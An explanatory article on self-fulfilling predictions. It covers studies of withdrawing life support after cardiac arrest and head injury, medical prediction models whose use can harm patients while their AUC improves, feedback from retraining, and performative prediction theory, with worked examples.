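Lagebrant, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy on long-term neurological outcome*, used real outcomes instead of expert opinion. They compared 497 patients from two international trials, whose doctors had withdrawn support for neurological reasons more than 72 hours after cardiac arrest, with patients from hospitals in South Korea and Italy where doctors rarely or never withdraw support. They matched the patients on a *propensity score*, an estimate of how likely a patient is to have support withdrawn, based on facts such as age and how long the heart had stopped. The patients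 in each pair also had the same number of unfavourable signs listed in the European guidelines, under which two or more mean that a poor outcome is likely.

No patient with two or more unfavourable signs made a good recovery, meaning independence in basic daily activities at six months, whether or not doctors withdrew support. Doctors continued treatment for 413 of these patients (326 Korean and 87 Italian), so the true rate of good recovery with continued treatment is unlikely to be above about 0.7%. This is the best evidence in the field that a pessimistic prognosis can be right for reasons other than withdrawal. Its weakness is that doctors who expect a poor outcome may treat a patient less intensively even if they never withdraw support.

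The results were very different when Lagebrant and colleagues included every patient they could match. At most one patient in 298 (0.3%) recovered well in the withdrawal group, compared with 18% of matched Korean patients and 26% of matched Italian patients. In their abstract, they present these figures as results for patients with an indeterminate prognosis (fewer than two unfavourable signs), but their results table gives the same figures for all matched patients, about half of whom had two or more signs.

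The correct figures for indeterminate patients must be higher. Of the 298 Korean pairs, 150 had two or more signs, and none of those patients recovered well. All 55 good recoveries among the Korean controls therefore came from the other 148, a rate of 37%. The same calculation for the Italian controls gives 43 out of 94, or 46%. The abstract also states that up to 18% of indeterminate patients might have recovered well without withdrawal, but this too is a share of the whole withdrawal group.

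These differences are concerning, but they are also large enough to raise doubts about the comparison. The patients whose doctors withdrew support were still unconscious several days after their cardiac arrest, and the study did not match patients on whether they were still unconscious at that point. If some of the Korean and Italian patients were already waking up by then, the groups were not comparable and the study exaggerates the harm. Doctors may also have noticed other bad signs that the researchers could not include in the matching.

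Lagebrant and colleagues avoided part of this problem in another comparison, which matched patients from the two trials with Korean and Italian patients regardless of whether anyone had withdrawn support. Good recoveries were about equally common in both groups, at 31–32%, although survival with severe disability was rarer in the trials. This comparison could easily miss good recoveries that withdrawal prevented. Even if 88 of the 497 patients would have recovered well, as the researchers' highest estimate implies, they would make up only about 3% of the 2,768 eligible trial patients, and differences in care between countries could hide an effect of that size. Withdrawal from patients with fewer than two signs probably did prevent some good recoveries, but the study doesn't show how many.

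### Head injury

*Recovery Potential in Patients Who Died After Withdrawal of Life-Sustaining Treatment* (Sanders, 2024) draws on data from TRACK-TBI, a study of head injuries at 18 American trauma centres. Sanders matched 80 of the 90 patients who died after doctors withdrew support with patients who had a similar propensity score (the estimated probability of withdrawal) but whose treatment continued. More than 30% of the withdrawals took place within three days of the injury, although recovery from a severe head injury can take much longer.

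Of the 56 paired patients with known outcomes at six months, 31 had died, even though their doctors had not withdrawn life support. More than 30% of the survivors had regained at least partial independence, though the Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking life-support decisions* puts this at more than 40%. Both percentages cover only the 25 survivors, so roughly one in seven to one in five of the 56 patients regained some independence.

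A later study by Shawn Eagle and colleagues in Pittsburgh compared outcomes over two years among more than 500 patients with severe head injuries. According to a January 2026 announcement by UPMC, the hospital group where they work, more than one in three could have achieved partial independence if doctors had not withdrawn support. Among patients who were fully dependent three months after the injury, more than a third could spend at least eight hours a day alone by the end of the second year. More than one in ten survivors improved during the second year.

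The last two findings apply only to patients who lived long enough to be counted. A patient who is alive but dependent at three months has survived the period when death is most likely, so a family deciding on the third day can't assume the same odds. But the findings do show that some patients recover only after a three- or six-month check. According to UPMC's *Timing of Recovery After Severe Traumatic Brain Injury* (2026), patients who go on to do well often don't start following commands until almost two weeks after the injury.

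Both studies share a weakness with the cardiac arrest study. Propensity scores can match patients only on recorded facts. A doctor who continues treatment may have seen a slight movement or a better scan, and a family that chooses withdrawal may know the patient was already in poor health. Sanders also found no match for ten patients, and the most severely injured patients are the hardest to match. Both problems would tend to make the patients who died look more likely to recover than they were.

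The studies also define recovery differently. Elmer and colleagues included patients who left hospital conscious but dependent on others, because such patients often improve later. Lagebrant and colleagues required independence at six months. The percentages for different conditions therefore can't be ranked.

### Survival with severe disability

Many of the patients who might have lived would have been severely disabled. In the cardiac arrest study, among matched patients with two or more unfavourable signs, 15% of the Korean controls and 25% of the Italian ones were alive at six months, all with severe disability. All the patients they were matched with had died. Withdrawal seems to have prevented no good recoveries in this group, but it did shorten some lives.

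Researchers usually count both death and severe disability as a "poor outcome", which affects whether a prognosis is self-fulfilling. Suppose doctors predict a poor outcome and withdraw life support, and the patient dies but would otherwise have survived with severe disability. Their prediction would have been correct even if they had continued support, but a prediction of death would have come true only because they withdrew it.

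The outcomes of the brain haemorrhage patients who received full support show what a family might be choosing between. After 90 days, 29 of the 107 patients still in the study had died, 23 were bedridden and needed constant help, and 23 had moderately severe disability. The other 32 had a good outcome, which for most meant walking without help but needing some assistance with daily life. The number with a good outcome had doubled from 16 at day 30.

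People differ on whether they would accept a one in five chance of being bedridden for a one in three chance of a good outcome. Supporters of withdrawal point out that it can spare patients suffering and relatives months of uncertainty, and that intensive care beds are scarce. A family that waits may also lose the chance to let the patient die by stopping the ventilator, because the patient may begin to breathe unaided. Those who urge caution reply that death is irreversible and that the early estimates families rely on are often too pessimistic.

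Few of the researchers think withdrawal is wrong in itself. Elmer and colleagues accept that relatives can properly choose it even when recovery is possible, and Eagle told UPMC that there are "absolutely situations" where it is the right decision. Mertens and colleagues think withdrawal can be highly reasonable, but that it becomes morally objectionable when doctors fail to acknowledge that their decision determined an uncertain outcome.

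An accurate prognosis matters more when the decision depends on what the patient would accept. A patient who would refuse to live with severe disability might choose withdrawal even with a 20% chance of a good recovery. But a family can't make that choice on the patient's behalf if doctors quote a 2% chance based on patients who died after other doctors withdrew support.

### What the guidelines require

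The most detailed rules cover coma after cardiac arrest. The *European Resuscitation Council and European Society of Intensive Care Medicine guidelines 2025* (2025) form the basis of the rules that Resuscitation Council UK publishes for British hospitals. Doctors should wait at least 72 hours after the heart restarts before drawing conclusions, and should first make sure that sedatives or other drugs are not causing the lack of response. No single test is completely accurate, so a poor outcome counts as likely only if an unconscious patient has at least two of these signs:

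- The pupils don't react to light and the eyes don't react to touch, 72 hours or more after the heart restarts.
- Signals from nerves in the arms don't reach the surface of the brain on either side, after at least 24 hours.
- A recording of the brain's electrical activity shows a "highly malignant" pattern, such as very little activity, after more than 24 hours.
- The blood contains more than 60 micrograms per litre of neuron-specific enolase, a protein that damaged nerve cells release, at 48 or 72 hours.
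- The patient has prolonged, continuous muscle jerks within the first 72 hours.
- A brain scan shows widespread damage from lack of oxygen.

The American Heart Association's 2025 guidelines also call for several kinds of test, but they count the 72 hours from when the patient's temperature returns to normal. This can mean a longer wait, because doctors cool some patients after a cardiac arrest. In a summary of those guidelines, Patel warns that many of the studies behind such tests have self-fulfilling prophecy bias.

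Good evidence supports requiring two signs. *Early Prediction of Neurological Outcome After Cardiac Arrest* (2026) describes an analysis of more than 4,000 patients in which any two kinds of test together identified poor outcomes accurately, while one alone was unreliable. *Implementation of locally processed neuron-specific enolase is associated with improved guideline-concordant neuroprognostication* (2026) cites studies in Europe and Asia that found almost no false positives. Where doctors commonly withdraw life support, withdrawal itself partly causes a low false positive rate, so results from countries where doctors rarely withdraw it deserve more weight.

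Under the British rules, doctors should also keep the assessment of prognosis separate from discussions about withdrawal, which should take account of the patient's wishes, age and other illnesses. This separation can't stop a prognosis from influencing the decision, and isn't meant to, but it makes it harder for doctors to withdraw life support on the basis of a test result without anyone asking what the patient would have wanted.

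A large group of patients have neither two bad signs nor a clearly good outlook. The European guidelines recommend observing these patients and testing them again, and the 2025 version added signs of a likely good outcome to make the group smaller. But doctors sometimes limit treatment early, as they did for about a third of the patients with an indeterminate prognosis in *Use of Prognostication Instruments in Prognostication Procedures of Postanoxic Coma Patients*, a study of German hospital patients.

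Doctors have no comparable rule for identifying which patients with severe head injuries are likely to recover. Risk calculators exist, but their designers meant them for planning clinical trials, and some patients with a high predicted risk later became independent. American families still typically have to decide about life support within 72 hours of the injury, according to the Harvard Gazette.

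## How an accurate model can harm the patients it describes

Doctors often get a prognosis from a statistical model instead of a bedside test. An *outcome prediction model* uses facts about a patient, such as age or blood results, to calculate the chance of a later event, such as a heart attack or survival for a year. Hospitals may use that number to decide treatment, for example by treating only patients above some threshold. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) proved that a model can rank patients just as well as before, or even better, after doctors start using it in a way that harms them. The usual argument for adopting a model, that it predicted outcomes accurately in a validation study, therefore doesn't show that using it is safe.

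### Treating the wrong patients

Their example is a hypothetical medical centre that gives palliative radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer. The treatment has side effects, so experts advise using it less. The centre decides to reserve it for the patients expected to live longest, for whom the side effects seem easier to justify. Researchers use the centre's old records to build a model that predicts six-month survival from tumour growth rate. Patients with fast-growing tumours tend to die sooner, so the centre stops giving them radiotherapy.

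Unfortunately, fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy than slow-growing ones. The centre has stopped giving the treatment to the patients it helped, while still giving it to those it doesn't help.

The paper gives no figures for this case, so these are invented. Suppose 100 patients have slow-growing tumours and 100 have fast-growing ones. Of those with slow-growing tumours, 80% survive six months with or without radiotherapy. Of those with fast-growing tumours, 50% survive six months with radiotherapy and 20% without it.

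| Six-month survivors | Slow tumours | Fast tumours | All patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before: everyone gets radiotherapy | 80 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 130 of 200 (65%) |
| After: only slow tumours get it | 80 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 100 of 200 (50%) |

The new policy causes 30 extra deaths within six months. To find the policy's effect on the AUC, we pair every survivor with every patient who died. The model predicts 80% survival for slow tumours and 50% for fast ones, so it ranks a pair correctly if the survivor had a slow tumour and the other patient had a fast one.

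- **Before:** 130 survivors and 70 deaths make 9,100 pairs. The model ranks 80 × 50 = 4,000 correctly and 50 × 20 = 1,000 wrongly, and the other 4,100 are ties. The AUC is (4,000 + 2,050) / 9,100, or about 0.66.
- **After:** 100 survivors and 100 deaths make 10,000 pairs. The model ranks 80 × 80 = 6,400 correctly and 20 × 20 = 400 wrongly, and 3,200 are ties. The AUC is (6,400 + 1,600) / 10,000, or 0.80.

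The AUC rises because all the extra deaths occur among patients the model had already ranked lower. Someone who checked only the AUC would conclude that the model worked better in practice than in testing.

The model's 50% survival figure was correct for patients with fast tumours who got radiotherapy. The centre mistakenly read a poor prognosis as a sign that treatment was futile. The old records couldn't show what would happen without radiotherapy, because the centre had given it to everyone. Radiotherapy raised survival by 30 percentage points for the patients with the worse prognosis and not at all for the others.

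Doctors use some real scores in a similar way. They use the Manchester score for small cell lung cancer to avoid overtreating patients with a poor prognosis, for whom they expect aggressive treatment to be futile. The paper cites this as an example and gives no evidence that the score has harmed anyone.

### How retraining hides the harm

Checking calibration would reveal the problem at first, because the model predicts that 50% of patients with fast tumours will survive, but only 20% do. If the model was calibrated on the old records, each prediction equals the group's old survival rate, so the gap between predicted and observed survival measures how much survival has changed. Here, survival has fallen by 30 percentage points, although the gap can't show whether the new policy caused the fall. However, researchers check calibration much less often than discrimination.

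A common response to poor calibration is to retrain the model on recent data. The retrained model predicts 80% survival for slow tumours and 20% for fast ones. It is perfectly calibrated and its AUC is still 0.80, so it looks excellent by both measures. The policy also seems easier to defend, because a 20% chance of survival looks more hopeless than 50%. But the new records include no patient with a fast tumour who got radiotherapy, so no one could learn from them that the treatment would have saved 30 more of every hundred such patients.

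*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar imaginary case involving ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. A hospital decides not to offer ECMO to patients whose predicted chance of survival is below 10%. Its model, trained on records from 2015 to 2020, predicts a 9% chance for a patient with severe lung failure who has had a stem-cell transplant. The hospital therefore refuses ECMO to such patients for the next five years, and they die. When the hospital retrains the model, the predicted chance falls to 0%. ECMO might have improved enough in those years to save some of these patients, but the hospital wouldn't find out, because it no longer uses ECMO on them.

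### When a higher AUC means harm

Van Amsterdam and colleagues analysed a simple setting to find out when this can happen. Patients differ in one recorded feature, which has two values, such as a fast or slow tumour. Each patient either gets a single treatment or doesn't, and a single outcome either happens or doesn't. Before the model is introduced, doctors treat either everyone or no one. Afterwards, they treat only the group for which the model predicts a higher chance of the outcome. The share of patients in each group stays the same.

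"When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies" calls a model, together with its treatment threshold, *self-fulfilling* if its AUC stays the same or rises once doctors use it. This differs from the causal definition, under which a prediction is self-fulfilling if it made its own outcome more likely. A model that everyone ignores would meet the AUC definition, because its AUC wouldn't change. The paper calls a model *harmful* to a group if the group has worse outcomes when doctors use the model to decide treatment than it had under the previous treatment policy.

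The old policy was the same for both groups and the new one isn't, so treatment changes for exactly one group. If the AUC rises, the gap between the groups must have widened. Either the predicted outcome became more common in the group where it was already more common, or it became less common in the other group. Anyone who knows which group's treatment changed can tell which happened and whether it was good or bad.

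The paper lists the eight possible cases, which fit into four rows here:

| What the model predicts | Who gets treatment now | Old policy | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Something desirable, such as survival | Patients with a high chance of it | Treat everyone | Harm | Benefit |
| Something desirable, such as survival | Patients with a high chance of it | Treat no one | Benefit | Harm |
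| Something undesirable, such as a heart attack | Patients with a high chance of it | Treat everyone | Benefit | Harm |
| Something undesirable, such as a heart attack | Patients with a high chance of it | Treat no one | Harm | Benefit |

The radiotherapy model belongs in the top row. Only the patients with fast tumours lost treatment, so a wider gap means those patients did worse. In the second row, the only change is that patients with a good prognosis start getting treatment, so a wider gap means they did better. A rising AUC therefore reflects harm in the first case and benefit in the second, even though both models predict survival and lead doctors to treat the same kind of patient.

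An ordinary treatment can lead to the kind of harm seen in the radiotherapy example. Suppose a treatment improves survival in both groups, and doctors who used to give it to everyone now reserve it for patients with a good prognosis. The patients who lose it will do worse, and the AUC will rise. This happens however accurate the model was before doctors used it, so good results in a validation study, even at other hospitals, can't rule out this harm. If doctors instead start treating only high-risk patients, the change does harm only if the treatment is bad for those patients. That is less likely, because regulators usually approve a treatment only after trials show that it helps on average.

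Van Amsterdam and colleagues also ran simulations in which they varied the sizes of the groups, the difference in risk between them and the effect of treatment. Some harmful models gained more than 0.1 in AUC, even though the treatment effects weren't extreme and didn't differ greatly between the groups. The simulations show that the problem can arise under ordinary conditions, but they don't show how many hospitals have it.

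The definition of harm covers only the outcome that the model predicts. Some patients with fast-growing tumours might prefer a shorter life without the side effects of radiotherapy, but the policy would still count as harmful to them. The definition also leaves out the benefit to other patients, which is the reason for many rationing decisions. If an intensive care unit has too few ventilators, withholding one from a patient with a poor prognosis may save someone else. The first row of the table can't represent that trade-off, because a hospital with a shortage could not have been treating everyone before.

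Few hospitals will match the other assumptions exactly either. Doctors usually treat some patients and not others before a model arrives, as they did with the comatose patients whose life support they withdrew. Most models use many features and produce a continuous range of risks, and doctors don't always follow a threshold. The AUC can also change because a hospital starts admitting different patients. The paper recommends the table only for reviewing a model that a hospital has already adopted without proper testing.

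### A model that stays calibrated

Suppose a model is calibrated on the old records, and doctors then use it to treat one group and not the other. By another theorem in the paper, the model stays calibrated only if, for each group, either the treatment stayed the same or the treatment has no effect on the outcome.

If a model is calibrated on the old records, its prediction for each group equals the group's old outcome rate. If it is also calibrated on the new records, the same prediction equals the group's new outcome rate, so the two rates are equal. If a group's treatment changed and its outcome rate didn't, the treatment makes no difference to that rate.

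The paper's summary concludes that models calibrated before and after deployment are "useless for decision-making", which is too strong. Suppose radiotherapy did nothing for fast tumours either. The prediction of 50% would remain correct after the centre stopped treating them, and those patients would avoid the side effects without losing any chance of survival. The model would have been useful even though it did not change the outcome it predicted. The theorem is also about the average in each group, which would stay the same if the centre stopped a treatment that saved some patients and killed an equal number of others.

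The theorem applies only to a single, unaltered model. The original radiotherapy model was calibrated before the new policy but not after it, while the retrained model was calibrated after the policy but not before. A hospital that retrained its model between the first and fifth years could therefore truthfully report good calibration in both years, even if survival had changed greatly.

### Warnings that look wrong because they worked

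When doctors act on a model's predictions, they change the outcomes used to judge it, which can make a useful model look worse and a harmful one look better. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a model gives 100 patients a 40% chance of a heart attack and another 100 a 10% chance, and that both figures are correct if nobody gets treatment. Doctors then treat the high-risk group, and its rate falls to 15%.

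| | Before treatment | After treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Heart attacks in the high-risk group | 40 of 100 | 15 of 100 |
| Heart attacks in the low-risk group | 10 of 100 | 10 of 100 |
| All heart attacks | 50 | 25 |
| AUC | 0.70 | 0.56 |

The number of heart attacks halves, but the AUC falls almost to chance. The model also appears badly calibrated, since it predicts a 40% risk for a group in which 15% have heart attacks. An auditor who looked only at AUC would keep the radiotherapy model, which causes 30 extra deaths, and withdraw this one, which prevents 25 heart attacks.

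Lenert, Matheny and Walsh pointed out in *Prognostic models will be victims of their own success, unless…* (2019) that the more a model and the treatments it prompts improve outcomes, the faster the model will appear to deteriorate. Balcarcel and colleagues give the example of a model warning that a patient with sepsis will develop dangerously low blood pressure within six hours. Staff give fluids and hydrocortisone, the patient's blood pressure holds, and the warning is recorded as a false alarm. If this happens often, staff may stop trusting the model and ignore warnings they should act on.

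This may explain some published reports of poor performance. Van Amsterdam and colleagues suggest that it could help explain results such as those of a 2021 evaluation of a widely used sepsis model, though they offer no evidence that it applied there.

Models also deteriorate for reasons unrelated to their own effects. *Moving beyond the benchmarks* (2026) describes a study that followed four machine learning models across 1.83 million records over two and a half years. Their performance gradually declined as the patient population changed. One hospital temporarily turned off its sepsis alerts during the first wave of COVID-19 because of shifts in the alerts. A fall in AUC is therefore weak evidence of success unless the hospital also knows how staff responded to the predictions. Balcarcel and colleagues recommend measuring how consistently staff follow them. If staff usually act on a warning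 and the predicted event then rarely happens, the warnings may well be working.

### Repeated retraining

Retraining can undo the benefit of a successful warning. In the heart attack example, a model retrained on the new records would give the high-risk group a 15% chance. If doctors treated only patients with a predicted risk above 20%, they would stop treating this group, and its heart attack rate would return to 40%. The next retraining would restore the 40% prediction, and doctors would resume treatment. The group would keep alternating between treatment and no treatment, and every model would be wrong while doctors were using it.

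A prognostic model may classify high-risk patients as low-risk because similar patients in its data got treatment that lowered their risk. Sperrin, Jenkins and colleagues warned of this in *Explicit causal reasoning is needed…*, a 2019 reply to Lenert and colleagues. Updating a successful model on new data makes the problem worse, because some of the new patients were treated in response to its warnings. Doctors deciding whether to treat someone need to know the risk without treatment, which a model trained only to match recorded outcomes doesn't give them.

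*Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (Liley, Emerson and colleagues, 2020) compares the problem to flu vaccination. People get vaccinated because the risk of flu is high, and the risk falls. Someone who looked only at the new figures might decide that vaccination was no longer necessary. In another hypothetical example, a score correctly identifies a drug as increasing the risk of an emergency hospital admission. Doctors take high-risk patients off the drug, and fewer of them need emergency care. If analysts then build a new score from the original prescriptions and the later admissions, the drug will look safer than it is.

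If analysts repeatedly replace a model with one trained on the latest outcomes, without allowing for the old model's effects, the predictions for a given kind of patient either settle at one value or eventually alternate between two. They alternate if the actual risk responds too strongly to the prediction. This result assumes that the analysts have unlimited data and that doctors intervene more strongly when the predicted risk is higher.

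Patients may not benefit even when the predictions settle. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a group's risk is 40% without treatment and that doctors' responses lower it by half the risk the model predicts.

| Model | Predicted risk | Actual risk when doctors use the model |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 40% | 20% |
| Retrained once | 20% | 30% |
| Retrained twice | 30% | 25% |
| Retrained three times | 25% | 27.5% |
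| After many retrainings | 26.7% | 26.7% |

The final model exactly predicts the risk patients face when doctors use it. But patients did better with the original model, which seemed to overstate their risk by 20 points. Doctors treat patients less intensively under the final model, so retraining may save money or spare patients side effects. But nobody chose that trade-off, which arose because the analysts were trying to make the predictions match the outcomes.

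Retraining can also make a better type of model look worse. Liley and colleagues simulated a crude model that assigned every patient one of two risks, about 73% or 20%, and a more flexible model whose form matched the way they had generated the risks. Without any intervention, the crude model's predictions were off by an average of 12.4 percentage points and the flexible model's by 5.6. They then simulated doctors acting on the crude model's scores, lowering the risk of patients with high scores and raising it for those with low scores. When they trained the flexible model on the resulting data, its average error was 19.7 points. A hospital that compared this with the crude model's original 12.4 might keep the crude model.

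Akhil Vaid and colleagues looked for similar effects in a simulation based on 130,000 intensive care admissions at two American institutions. ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) reports their results as specificity, the share of patients without the predicted outcome whom a model correctly does not flag. Lower specificity means more false alarms.

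| What the simulated hospital did | Result |
|---|---|
| Used a model that predicts death, then retrained it once | The model lost 9–39% of its specificity |
| Used a model that predicts kidney injury, then built a new one to predict death | The new model lost 8–15% of its specificity |
| Used both models at the same time | Each reduced the other's effective accuracy by 1–28% |

In the second scenario, a model can be inaccurate even if nobody has used it before. If a warning leads doctors to prevent a complication, they may also prevent a death that would have followed. The patient's records then show early signs of danger followed by survival, so a new model trained on such records will underestimate how dangerous those signs are. In the third scenario, acting on one model's prediction makes the other's out of date. Mount Sinai, the hospital group where Vaid worked, says in *What Is the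 Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?* that the models would need freshly gathered data each time, which can be costly or impractical.

No doctor acted on these predictions, so the size of the losses depends on how strongly Vaid and colleagues assumed predictions would affect care. The wide ranges are a reason not to apply any one figure to a particular hospital. The simulation is better evidence that a single retraining can do damage, and that hospitals need a record of which patients' care a model influenced, than it is of how large the losses would be.

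Official guidance still concentrates on how well models predict. Van Amsterdam and colleagues found this emphasis in the monitoring plans of both the American and the European medicines regulators. *PRIME 2.0* (2025), a checklist for AI in heart imaging, recommends monitoring a model continuously and, if its performance drops, finding out why before refining it. That precaution could prevent a needless change to the heart attack model, if investigators discovered that its warnings had worked. It wouldn't help patients with fast-growing tumours if the hospital monitored only the AUC, because the AUC went up.

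## Models that change the data they are judged on

A hospital that keeps retraining a risk model on its latest patients can end up with exactly correct predictions but worse outcomes than under the first model, as in the 26.7% example above. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) proposed a general theory of models that change their own data and founded the branch of machine learning that shares its name. The theory defines a good model in two ways, but a model can meet either definition and still be bad for the people it describes.

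### The distribution map

A model contains adjustable numbers, written together as θ (theta). In a bank's credit model, they might be the weights on income and existing debts. Each data point z would then record one borrower's income and debts, and whether the borrower later defaulted. Most machine learning assumes that the data come from the same distribution whichever model the bank uses. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues replace this fixed distribution with a *distribution map*, D(θ), which gives the distribution of data that results when the bank uses model θ.

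The distribution map extends the response function f from a single announced probability to a whole model applied to many people. It also allows the facts about those people to change, as well as the outcomes. For example, borrowers might close a credit card because they have heard that open cards lower their score.

The *loss*, ℓ(z; θ), measures how wrong model θ is about data point z, for example by squaring the difference between the predicted and actual outcomes. A model's *performative risk* is its average loss (E means "average") on the data that its own use produces:

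PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ)

To measure it, the bank would put the model into use, collect the data that follow, and average the model's loss on them. θ appears twice because the choice of model affects both the predictions and the data used to judge them.

A *performatively optimal* model has the lowest performative risk of all:

θ_PO = the θ that minimises E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ)

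This compares every model on the data that its own use would produce. A *performatively stable* model only has to be the best on one set of data, the set that its own use produces:

θ_PS = the θ that minimises E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ_PS)

If the bank uses a stable model and retrains on the resulting data, it gets the same model back. It can therefore check stability using data from that model alone. To check optimality, it would have to know how people would respond to every other model.

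The theory assumes that people respond the same way each time the same model is deployed, and that D(θ) describes the data after they have adjusted. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) point out in *Dissecting Performative Prediction* that drivers may adjust to a new navigation system within hours, while loan applicants may take years.

### Repeated retraining

Suppose a town forecasts attendance at its weekly market, in hundreds of people. A higher forecast attracts more stallholders, who attract more visitors, so attendance is 10 + 0.5 × the forecast. Each week the town uses the latest attendance as its next forecast. The table shows what happens when the first forecast is 0, both with this multiplier of 0.5 and with a multiplier of 1.2.

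| Times retrained | 10 + 0.5 × forecast | 10 + 1.2 × forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 15 | 22 |
| 3 | 17.5 | 36.4 |
| 4 | 18.75 | 53.7 |
| 10 | 19.98 | 259.6 |

With a response of 0.5, the forecast settles at 2,000 visitors, because a forecast of 2,000 brings exactly 2,000. Each new forecast is half as far from 2,000 as the one before. With a response of 1.2, every increase in the forecast brings a larger increase in attendance, so the forecast keeps rising. A real market would eventually run out of visitors, but until then every forecast would be too low, by a growing amount.

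Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues proved a general version of this result. If the model changes by one unit, the data move by at most ε, the *sensitivity* of the distribution map. This movement is measured by the "earth mover's distance", the average distance that data points must travel to turn one distribution into the other. If the data move by one unit, the slope of the loss changes by at most β, its *smoothness*. The loss must also be *strongly convex*, which means it curves upward like a bowl and its slope rises by at least γ for each unit the model moves. A one-unit change in the model therefore changes the slope by at most εβ, which moves the bottom of the bowl by at most εβ/γ.

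The retrained model will be at the bottom of the bowl. If ε < γ/β, there is exactly one stable model. Each retraining multiplies the distance to it by at most εβ/γ, which is less than 1, so retraining leads to it from any starting point. For squared error, β and γ are equal, so the theorem requires a sensitivity below 1. The market with a response of 0.5 meets this condition, and the one with 1.2 does not. At exactly 1, no forecast is stable, and the town's forecast would rise by 10 every week.

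Retraining can fail if any of the conditions is missing. To show why the loss must be strongly convex, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues use a loss that is a straight line in θ. Suppose the loss is the outcome times θ, θ can be anything from −1 to 1, and the outcome is 0.01 × θ. If the current model is 1, the outcome is 0.01, and the model with the lowest loss is −1. Using that model makes the outcome −0.01, and the best model is then 1 again. Retraining jumps between 1 and −1 forever, even though the model barely changes the data, because the lowest point of a straight line is always at one end of the range. Another of their examples lacks smoothness. It adds a term to the loss whose slope changes sharply when the data change, so even with a sensitivity of only 0.1, the retrained model jumps between 2 and −5.

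A further theorem limits how far apart stable and optimal models can be:

distance between θ_PO and θ_PS ≤ 2Lε/γ

Here L is the most that the loss can change when the data move by one unit. If the data respond weakly to the model, ε is small, and a company that keeps retraining will end up close to the optimal model. If the data respond strongly, the limit may be too loose to be useful.

To test retraining on more realistic data, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues simulated a bank. They took 18,357 records from a public credit dataset, about 45% of them from people who had defaulted, and trained a standard statistical model to predict default from ten facts about each person. They assumed that applicants could alter three of these facts: how much of their available credit they used, how many credit lines they had open and how many property loans they had. After each retraining, the simulated applicants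 changed these figures to lower their predicted risk, but the changes did not affect whether they defaulted.

Retraining settled within a few rounds when applicants responded weakly but never settled when they responded strongly. The theorem guaranteed convergence only for the weakest response tested, 0.01. A method that needs less computation, adjusting the model by one small step each round, also settled for weak responses, although none of the tested values met its theorem's condition. The conditions are therefore stricter than this problem required. But the researchers invented the applicants' behaviour, so the simulation can't show whether real applicants respond weakly enough for retraining to settle.

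Later work extended the theory to more practical settings, where a company sees only a stream of individual records rather than a whole distribution. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe a proof that, under similar conditions, a company can update its model after every record and still approach the stable model. Releasing every update works well if people respond weakly to the model. If they respond strongly, it works better to collect more records before each release, because each release changes the data.

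The original theorem also excludes most neural networks, because their loss isn't bowl-shaped in their parameters. In *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks*, Mofakhami, Mitliagkas and Gidel (2023) avoided this problem by measuring changes in a model's predictions instead of its parameters. Squared error is bowl-shaped in the predictions, however complicated the network is. But their result requires a stricter limit on how the data respond, under which a new model can make some kinds of data more or less common but can't create kinds that didn't already occur. They tested it on real data with a simulated response, modelled on social media users who edit a post after an automatic filter rejects it.

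### Why stability is a weak standard

Suppose a restaurant critic is so influential that diners and lenders make all of the critic's forecasts come true. If the critic gives a restaurant a 30% chance of closing within a year, its chance of closing becomes 30%. The response function is f(p) = p, so every forecast is a fixed point, perfectly calibrated and performatively stable.

These forecasts are not equally useful. If the critic gives every restaurant a 50% chance of closing, half of them close, unpredictably, and the average squared error is 0.25, the highest possible here. If the critic announces 0% for every restaurant, none closes, and if the critic announces 100%, they all close, so the error is zero in both cases. But a critic who started at 50% and retrained on the results would stay at 50% forever, because the new data would always match the forecast. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare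 stable models to echo chambers for this reason.

For the critic, the theorem on the distance between stable and optimal models rules out no possible distance. L and ε are 1 and γ is 2, so the limit is 1, the full distance from 0% to 100%.

Stricter tests of calibration don't solve the problem either. In the 2025 paper that used randomised forecasts to get round jumps in f, Perdomo studied a demanding standard called *performative multicalibration*. A forecaster chooses a collection of tests, each of which is a function c of a person's features x and the forecast p. The forecasts pass if, for every test,

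|E[c(x, p) × (y − p)]| ≤ a small tolerance

where y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If c is 1 for women over 60 and 0 for everyone else, passing means that forecast errors for women over 60 nearly cancel out. If the only test is c = 1 for everyone, the forecasts just have to be right on average, much like the correct public predictions of 1954.

Perdomo proved that a forecaster can find such forecasts efficiently for many rich collections of tests, even if f has jumps, as long as the forecasts affect people's outcomes but not their features. In one version, the algorithm takes cases one at a time, adds up the past errors on similar cases with similar forecasts, and searches for a forecast at which those errors balance. Each round produces a forecasting rule, and the final forecaster picks one of these rules at random for each new person.

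For 100 tests and a million cases, the guaranteed tolerance is about two percentage points, with 95% confidence. The tolerance is an average over the whole population, so forecasts for a group that makes up a tenth of it could still be off by about 20 points.

Perdomo also proved that forecasts that pass a suitable set of tests are performatively stable, but such forecasts may be useless. Suppose announcing p makes the actual chance one point higher than p if p is 50% or less, and one point lower if p is above 50%. As on the commuters' road, no single forecast is correct, but a forecaster who randomly announces either 50% or a tiny bit more is right on average. These forecasts pass every test in which c changes only gradually with p, with an error that the forecaster can make as small as they like.

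The forecasts also explain none of the variance in the outcomes, so someone who knows them can predict the event no better than someone who knows only its average frequency. Their average squared error is about 0.25, the worst any forecast could achieve. Always announcing 0% would reduce it to 0.01, because the event would then happen only 1% of the time, and always announcing 100% would do equally well.

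### Lowering the loss by steering

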